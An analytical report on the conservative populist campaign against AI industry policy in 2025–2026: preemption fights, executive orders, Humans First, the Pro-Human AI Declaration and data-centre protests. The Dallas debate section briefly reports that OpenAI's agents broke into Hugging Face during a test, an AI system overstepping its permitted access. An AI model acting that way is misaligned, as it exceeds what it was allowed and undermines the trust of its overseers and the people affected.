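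Bannon's most concrete claim is about jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) quotes Bannon's response on the show, that without action there would be "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30". AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working* recounts that he later told ABC News AI could "crush the working class". Amodei's forecast supports only the first of these claims, because it concerns office jobs that mostly go to graduates. It is also odd for Bannon to rely on an AI executive to predict the labour market. Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he called such people "boy geniuses" and said "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything"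 outside a narrow area of technology.

Bannon calls the wider system "techno-feudalism". Livingston's *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism* traces the word to a book by Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing economist and former Greek finance minister. Varoufakis argues that the owners of digital platforms now collect rent from everyone who depends on them, much as lords did from peasants, instead of earning profits in a competitive market. Bannon used the term in a *New York Times* interview in July 2024, so his objection is older than the moratorium. The comparison fits a dominant app store better than it fits AI, where several companies compete hard and customers can switch between them. It would fit AI much better if one company pulled far ahead.

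Bannon's attacks on the industry's closeness to the government reflect the same thinking. Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy* quotes him as saying on *War Room*, "This is not capitalism. This is corporatism and crony capitalism." The strongest form of his argument is that the government should not do favours for companies whose owners keep the profits and decide in private what to build. One can accept this argument without sharing his view of the founders.

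### The technology right's case

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, thinks that America is in a race with China that it might not survive losing, and that regulation would slow America down. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, adds that Sacks expects great benefits from AI and considers every delay harmful. Axios reported in May 2026 that most people in the White House agreed that light regulation and eliminating most state AI laws would win the race.

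Ted Cruz and others had already argued for a single national rule, and the investor Marc Andreessen said that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." A large company can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, but a company with ten employees may not be able to. Another argument for a national rule is that developers usually release one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators.

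These arguments are stronger against some laws than others. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had passed by November 2025, puts its safety requirements on some of the largest AI companies, so it seems unlikely to kill a start-up. The White House also often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills in the states, but most bills never become law. On growth, Trump credited his policies with trillions of dollars of investment. Investors had committed that money while states were passing AI laws, which suggests that the laws had not yet deterred many of them.

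The China argument is harder to dismiss, because a rule that delays American companies by a few months could matter if the race is close. How much it matters depends on the rule. Requiring a company to publish its safety plan delays it far less than making it wait for a licence, but the technology right tends to talk about both as if they were licensing requirements.

Some conservatives defend AI on populist grounds. In Human Events' *ALLUM BOKHARI to JACK POSOBIEC* (2026), Allum Bokhari, who spent years accusing technology companies of censoring the right, says AI will weaken bureaucrats, the media and Hollywood by ending their monopoly on information. He wants conservatives to keep their anger at the people who run the companies separate from their view of the technology. Bannon would presumably answer that the two can't be separated while those people own the technology. Bokhari's argument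 also depends on the companies continuing to avoid censorship, and he credits Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, with having already changed their minds about censorship once.

### Preemption in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it because few want to vote against the military. On November 17, 2025, Steve Scalise, the second-ranking Republican in the House, said that party leaders were considering adding preemption to that year's bill. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that Scalise and Sacks led the effort and wanted to head off rules in New York and California.

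Trump endorsed it the next day. He wrote that the country had to have "one Federal Standard" instead of fifty sets of state rules, and promised it would protect children and prevent censorship. In *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, Duball suggested that Trump's support might win over Republicans who had opposed the moratorium.

The best-known Republican critics remained opposed. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, wrote within hours that preemption "takes away our sovereignty" and that slipping it into the defence bill insulted voters. Sarah Huckabee Sanders objected again, and Josh Hawley suggested that industry lobbying had revived the plan. Bannon told his audience on November 19 that the plan's backers wanted to pass it "in the dark of night" inside another enormous bill. As with the moratorium, he attacked the way the measure would pass at least as much as what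 it would do, which was shrewd because listeners with no opinion about AI could still dislike the method.

The defence bill passed in December without preemption. Bannon's side again claimed a victory, but his part is harder to see than in July, with no equivalent this time of his phone call to Marsha Blackburn. Unlike the budget bill that had carried the moratorium, a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed Democratic help. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, had called preemption a poison pill and said "we will block it". But opposition from Republican governors and broadcasters made it harder to blame Democrats alone for holding up money for the troops.

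### What the December 2025 order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. A president cannot repeal a state law or override one by decree. Federal law displaces state law only when Congress has passed a statute, or has given an agency the power to make rules that do so. So the order, printed in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead tells federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

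- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfere with commerce between states.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list lose access to some leftover money from BEAD, the same broadband programme that Cruz had used, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their own grants.
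- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
- Trump's advisers must draft a preemption law for Congress.

The order calls for the draft law to exempt child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Those exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

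Lawyers doubted the plan as soon as a draft leaked in November. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank, told Duball that the Justice Department normally defends a standard that Congress has already set, while here it "would be using litigation to create one". Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, said that the draft hardly explained how any state law forces an AI model to deceive people. The signed order requires the FTC to build a policy on that argument but offers only one example, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", and says only that the ban "may" make models produce false results.

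In a statement quoted by Raw Story, Bannon said that "after two humiliating face plants on must-pass legislation" the other side had resorted to an "entirely unenforceable" order. He blamed "tech bros" who were turning Trump's base against him while enriching themselves. In an interview with Axios that month, he described the alliance with the technology companies as a trap for Trump, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*. The claim that advisers had misled the president let listeners oppose the policy and stay loyal, but it was not very plausible, because Trump himself had called for preemption three weeks before the order. *The Hill* found other Republicans unhappy that Trump had gone around Congress but unwilling to criticise him directly. Marjorie Taylor Greene was the exception, but she had fallen out with Trump over much more than AI, and she left Congress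 in January 2026.

Bannon was also only partly right that nobody could enforce the order. It cannot cancel a state's law, but the Justice Department can sue and the Commerce Department can withhold money. A state might back down under either threat before a court rules.

### The order and Congress in 2026

Federal pressure may have led Colorado to weaken its AI Act. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as saying the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal pressure probably helped, but Colorado had already postponed the law in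 2025 because of complaints from businesses and Polis himself, so it might have weakened the law anyway.

The FTC was slower, and did not ask for comments on its policy statement until July 1, almost four months after the deadline in the order. The statement was still only a proposal in late November. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that its main target was the Colorado law, which the state had already repealed. In August the Justice Department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn photographs of people into nudes, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This helped Bannon's side, because Trump had promised to protect children and his lawyers were now helping a billionaire fight a law against sexual deepfakes.

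The technology right could still reach Trump faster than the populists. In May 2026 he planned to sign an order under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, and Bannon and other Trump loyalists had just signed a letter asking for something stricter. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg called Trump on the day he was due to sign, and he postponed the signing indefinitely. Sacks argued that voluntary testing would become a licensing requirement in practice, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Semafor reports that the three men found allies at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff.

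Sacks's worry about a later president was reasonable. His claim that testing would hold America back is weaker because two of the leading American developers were willing to accept testing, although large companies sometimes welcome rules that burden their rivals more. Musk and Zuckerberg had their own interests, since both run companies that build advanced AI.

Two weeks later Trump suggested making the public a partner in the AI companies. Fortune (2026) linked the suggestion to anger in his own base and to a similar idea from Senator Bernie Sanders. A public stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits. It would also give the government a financial reason to be lenient with the companies, which is close to what Bannon means by crony capitalism.

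By December 2026 Congress had passed no preemption law. On March 20 the White House had sent it a framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered some federal rules in exchange for the state ones. One safety group still told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

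The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones standing. California could therefore keep its stricter rules, which is nearly the reverse of what Sacks and Cruz wanted. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress that month, which improved the proposal's chances. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is now possible. Bannon has therefore got much of what he wanted on preemption, but whether that lasts now depends mostly on Democrats.

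### The Dallas debate

On September 9, 2026, Joe Allen debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, at a right-wing policy event in Dallas. Trump was about to speak to a Republican convention across town. Allen told the crowd that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that would take their jobs. He used the phrase five times, according to Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’*. He called the process "the greater replacement", a play on the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. He also compared opposing a data centre to opposing a mosque, arguing that the people inside "don't want the same future I do".

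Gizmodo called Allen's examples extremely racist and the message a form of xenophobia, and the mosque comparison makes that hard to dispute. Comparing AI to immigrants is also misleading, because immigrants decide for themselves to move, while a company builds an AI system, owns it and profits from it. Allen said that "these immigrants are out of control" and mentioned Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into it during a test in July, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August. But talk of invading immigrants draws attention away from OpenAI, which was running the test. Allen made a better argument, which puts the responsibility back on the company, when he said that prosecutors would charge human employees who whispered to a child to kill himself.

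Lonsdale replied that AI continued an American tradition of growth through new technology, such as the railroads and the first aeroplanes. He also suggested that "psyops from China" were behind complaints about AI. In *AI loses a Dallas debate*, Ben Smith (2026) reports Allen's answer that the charge rested partly on an X post about 200 obscure accounts. Gizmodo reports that Lonsdale instead blamed a "psyop from the left", and he may have said both. Foreign governments do run influence campaigns, but 200 obscure accounts could hardly have created a worry that half the country shares.

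Smith thought that Allen had dominated and that Lonsdale seemed surprised to be on the defensive. Gizmodo's writer, who was not in the room, judged by the applause that the crowd was evenly split at first and moved towards Allen. Neither account mentions a vote, and people who attend an event for the new right are not typical Republicans. The debate is therefore better evidence that Allen can now beat a well-known investor in front of conservative activists than of what Republicans in general think. Allen ended up calling for "big daddy gummint" to step in, although his book had warned that fear of AI would give the government an excuse to take control. Others at the event were less alarmed, including the writer Curtis Yarvin, who said that Silicon Valley's engineers were "high on their own supply".

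### What Republican voters think

Polls have found that many Republicans worry about AI. In a summer 2025 Pew survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to UnHerd (2025). In a May 2026 CBS News/YouGov poll, most conservatives, like most liberals and moderates, thought government policy would not make sure that people use AI "in the right way". Gold, in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, also cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which majorities in both parties wanted the government to regulate AI.

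The highest figures come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI. In its May 2026 poll of Republican voters, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that "pose a national security threat". The higher support for blocking is a reason to be cautious about both figures. Blocking a model is a stronger step than testing it, and the government would have to test a model to know whether it was a threat. More people probably supported blocking because the question described the models as dangerous. A question that mentioned delays or competition with China would probably have found less support.

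YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning group, found in November 2025 that adults opposed congressional preemption of state AI laws by three to one. The poll covered all adults, so the ratio may not hold for Republicans or Trump voters. Most people had probably thought very little about preemption, which makes their answers sensitive to how a pollster describes it.

The polls support Bannon's claim that the White House was out of step with its own voters on AI. They don't show that those voters got their views from *War Room*, since Democrats worry about AI just as much and few of them listen to Bannon. Republicans also don't share all of his side's conclusions. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 61 percent of them were not confident that the government could regulate AI effectively, which fits poorly with Allen's call for it to step in. R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*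 reproduces a comment by Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, about a "vocal and growing group of conservatives" who distrust new technology in general. That description fits the posse better than the average Republican, who may worry about AI without considering it a high priority.

Bannon had predicted that Trump's support for AI would cost Republicans the 2026 midterms. Republicans did lose, but Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. At one of Allen's church talks, Gold met a self-described "Trumpy" who wanted AI development to slow down but still called herself a true supporter of the president. So far the evidence suggests that the base shares many of the posse's worries, but it doesn't show that the base follows the posse or would desert Trump over them.

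## Humans First and the alliance with the left since late 2025

*War Room* could get its listeners to make thousands of calls to the Senate, but it had no local groups and few listeners on the left. Joe Allen wanted a movement that also included disaffected liberals. In 2025 he found partners at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches the dangers of advanced AI and lobbies on them. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen says he began talking that summer with two CAIS leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, about starting a group. By the end of the year CAIS had recruited him as an adviser. The new group, Humans First, took its name from a phrase Allen had been using since at least May.

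Allen doubted that AI would ruin everyone, but he thought his partners' warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on, even if exaggerated.

### From the studio to the church hall

Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026. Allen left *War Room* after five years to help start the group, and Bannon gave him airtime to promote it. The group held nine town halls in March, beginning with four in Florida, where it backed a bill from Governor Ron DeSantis that would require a parent's permission for children to open accounts with companion chatbots. Amy Kremer, who led the group's conservative wing, took supporters to the office of the state House speaker, who was refusing to hold a vote on the bill. Humans First wanted people to show up in person, whereas the *War Room* audience usually pressed politicians by phone.

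The New York town hall took place in a church on the Upper West Side. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* puts the crowd at close to 75 and describes it as politically mixed. Spitfire News reported more than 50 people and found that they leaned liberal. All three organisers who spoke came from the left, including Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak. If the other town halls drew similar crowds, all nine together reached fewer than 700 people, while one episode of *War Room* probably reaches tens of thousands.

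The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies and their largest investors. Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, shared a critical essay on X and called the group "a censorship power play". His post received more than 21 million views, according to X, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

A month later, Humans First abandoned its cross-party form and announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer as its chair. Kremer had started out in the Tea Party, the anti-tax movement of 2009, and co-founded Women for Trump. She also helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, but did not join the attack. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she says the joint group was a great idea in theory but "it just wasn't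 going to work", because left and right talk and organise so differently.

That is plausible, but she knew about those differences when she joined. Transformer concludes that the attacks from Sacks's side also played a significant part, since Trump distrusts groups friendly with Democrats. Allen left over the split. He conceded that nonpartisanship might be "a pipe dream" but suggested he was willing to pursue it anyway. The left wing was supposed to become a separate organisation, but by August McCoy had also left and nobody had announced a new director.

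### Is it a front?

Jordan Schachtel, the conservative writer whose essay Sacks shared, argues in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that Humans First is a fake grassroots group built by effective altruists. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and their movement funds much AI safety work. He says the donors are progressives whom conservatives would never trust, so they needed conservative figures such as Allen to sell regulation to the right.

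Schachtel is right about where the group came from. Two CAIS employees founded it, and CAIS gave it a startup loan. By early 2024, CAIS had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer reports this figure even though it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it is a more believable source on this point than Schachtel.

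Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given CAIS money for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". These statements could all be technically true, but she also told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid its loan from CAIS, and she would not say how large the loan was. Schachtel complains that the group's website left out its founders. The organisers did tell reporters about CAIS when asked, but a group that campaigns against big money in politics should have disclosed the connection without being asked.

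The rest of Schachtel's case is much weaker. He says the real aim is censorship, yet he names no Humans First proposal that would restrict political speech. He also concedes the scepticism of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be genuine. Bannon's clearly is, because his show had attacked transhumanism for almost five years before Humans First existed. Some people on the left have the opposite suspicion. Spitfire News recalls critics who told Politico that CAIS and similar groups were a "smokescreen" for the largest AI companies, which CAIS denied. The two suspicions conflict, because Humans First could not easily serve both the companies and the people trying to restrict them.

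The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* replies to Schachtel that a few safety activists set up a group to engage conservatives and then handed it over to them, which "sounds like coalition-building, not deceit". The magazine opposes data centres and welcomed the new allies, but its argument is stronger than Schachtel's, because Kremer chairs the group and most of the people she has hired come from Trump's campaigns or the movement around him. Effective altruists gave up most of their means of controlling the group, although an unpaid loan of unknown size is still a form of leverage.

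### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Left and right found it easier to sign the same document than to run the same organisation. In early January 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit whose lobbyist had credited Bannon and Mike Davis in 2025, gathered about 90 people at a Marriott in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that church leaders, union officials, progressive organisers and MAGA broadcasters did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Allen attended at the invitation of Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of FLI.

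FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Musk and Sam Altman had signed its previous principles, from 2017, and then went on to build the kind of systems those principles were about. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, said that companies tend to dominate any meeting they attend.

FLI published the result on March 4. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon and Beck among the first signers, alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. The American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America also signed. By December 5 the total had reached 908 people and 313 organisations. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was among the later signers.

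*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. Its most far-reaching demand is a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely, along with strong public support. It also calls for:

- a working off switch on powerful AI systems;
- independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, if it is not obvious that people could control them;
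- testing of chatbots before release, as with drugs, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts;
- no legal personhood for AI; and
- criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

Even the least popular position won approval from 94 percent of those in New Orleans, but FLI chose the guests and many of the principles commit nobody to very much. Nearly everyone can agree that the benefits of AI "should be shared broadly". A union leader will probably want to do that through collective bargaining, which the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body, raised in a separate statement supporting the "spirit" of the principles. Bannon's listeners may well prefer other means. The demands on superintelligence and criminal penalties are much more specific, and Bannon and Rice both signed them.

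The preamble also takes up Allen's main theme, warning of "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Transhumanism had barely featured in the fight over the moratorium, but now teachers' unions and former Democratic officials were endorsing a mild version of his complaint. Allen told Nguyen that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement", even though a research nonprofit had just set up the group where he was a senior fellow.

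In FLI's polling, 73 percent of Trump voters and 89 percent of Harris voters chose human control over fast, lightly regulated development, according to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s website. Few people would reject keeping "humans in charge", so the gap between the two groups is probably more informative than either number.

### Asking Trump to approve AI models

The new, conservative Humans First made its first big demand of Trump in May, when he was considering an executive order on vetting advanced models. The group sent him a letter on May 15, which Axios published on May 18. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* quotes the letter's central request for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) before companies deploy it. The group wrote that these models can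 already, or soon will, help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. It compared them with nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government strictly controls.

Bannon said the letter "takes us next level", and he was right. In the moratorium fight, his side only had to stop Congress from acting, and conservatives could join simply because they wanted their own states to keep making the rules. The letter called for a new federal power, unlike anything in a state law that lets a victim sue over a deepfake, to keep a product off the market before it had harmed anyone. This amounted to the licensing requirement that Sacks feared.

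It is less clear how much of the MAGA base the letter represented. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that about three dozen of the 61 signers were church leaders. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Jason Van Beek of FLI and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who both work professionally on AI safety. Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, had recommended Kremer to CAIS. The signers may all sincerely support Trump, but some were proposing a policy to him that safety groups already wanted.

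Trump did not adopt the letter's proposal. Axios reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. Days after the letter, he postponed even the weaker, voluntary plan. On June 2 he signed an order that, according to CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor*, asked companies to show the government their frontier models 30 days before release. The earlier plan had allowed up to 90 days, and neither version made testing compulsory.

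Within ten days of the order, the government turned to export controls and directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kerry, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, 2026). *License to model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, puts the word "voluntary" in quotation marks because companies that declined a review could face immediate export controls.

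Bannon's side could take some comfort from this, since the White House had accepted that some models were too dangerous to treat like ordinary software. But export controls restrict which foreigners can use a model. They don't require a company to prove that the model is safe for Americans, and they don't address jobs or children. The White House also gave national security as its reason, so there is little sign that the letter caused the change. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quoted a source who said that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". The source was anonymous and may have wanted to belittle the group, but the June order is consistent with that description. Chris Barron, a spokesman for Humans First, replied that the president would eventually understand what his base wanted.

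### Data centres

Humans First had much more opportunity outside Washington. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, need a lot of electricity and often water. The New Republic reported that by July 2026 seven in ten Americans opposed them, including a majority of Republicans. That month New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted their construction across the state for a year. On July 18 Humans First held a national day of protest with events in nearly 150 counties.

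Transformer's reporter went to one of the protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people marched through wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Renee Spaziani, a local organiser, learned only that day that Kremer had helped organise the January 6 rally. The protesters the reporter spoke to were Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and hardly any knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. Humans First had mostly invited existing local campaigns to sign up, so its map of events shows how widespread the anger was, but not how many people follow Kremer or Bannon.

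The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Bannon backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centres nationwide. He said that unless the country got AI right, "none of that other stuff is going to matter". The proposal had no co-sponsors in the Senate and 14 in the House, all Democrats.

Trump took the opposite side, writing that communities could only oppose data centres if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator from Montana, argued the point better by comparing data centres to the timber mills, mines and factories that his state's workers had lost. Construction brings well-paid work, but a finished data centre needs far fewer people than a factory, and its neighbours may pay more for electricity. The investor Joe Lonsdale, whom Allen later debated in Dallas,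 blamed the "BBC", meaning Bernie, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party, and said they all wanted America to lose. The charge fits Bannon poorly, since he wants to deny China every American chip.

Some governors were already moving away from Trump's position. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both promoted the economic benefits of data centres. According to The Jerusalem Post, both then moved to pause or restrict some projects. Campaign advertisements criticising data centres had run in more than 70 congressional races since 2025, so many candidates evidently thought the issue would win votes. Blocking a project can protect a community's water and power supply, but the developer can build elsewhere, and AI development may not slow at all.

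### Sanders, Bannon and China

On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which FLI organised and several hundred people attended. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also backed a pause on advanced AI.

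The two men disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to use his summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In April, Sanders had brought American and Chinese scientists together over objections from Trump's treasury secretary. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He wanted to stop China from getting American chips on either the open market or the black market.

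This matters for the alliance because the technology right's best argument is that rules at home would let China win. Sanders answers that both countries should stop together, which would require each to verify that the other had stopped. Bannon wants to hold China back so that America has time to be careful. But China could still make progress with its own chips and open models, and the Chinese government has less reason to trust America over a treaty while America is trying to cut it off.

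The positions are a little closer than they sounded on stage. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, lists export controls and international agreements among the ways to stop superintelligence abroad. American negotiators could also offer to sell China more chips if it accepted inspections. Bannon has shown no interest in such a bargain.

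They also differ over who should be in charge. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place, with prison terms of up to 20 years for people who broke the ban. Bannon said Congress would take too long and that "this is going to have to be executive action" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). He was therefore relying on Trump, and Sanders had just called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing". Progressives have a further reason to hesitate. Spitfire News had pointed out in March that Trump's administration would enforce any federal law the alliance won, and that checking children's ages online could mean collecting everyone's identity documents. Nearly everyone at the New York town hall had said they feared mass surveillance.

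Neither Bannon nor Humans First appears to have endorsed the bill, which had not become law by December. Bannon signed the Declaration, but its ban on superintelligence would end if scientists and the public were satisfied, while the bill's ban would not. In October Humans First published its own "America First AI Policy". Its export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*) are the two measures that set it apart from the left's plans. Sanders could probably accept some version of the export controls. The visa restrictions are part of Bannon's older quarrel with Musk over foreign workers, and many of the progressives who came to the church in New York would reject them.
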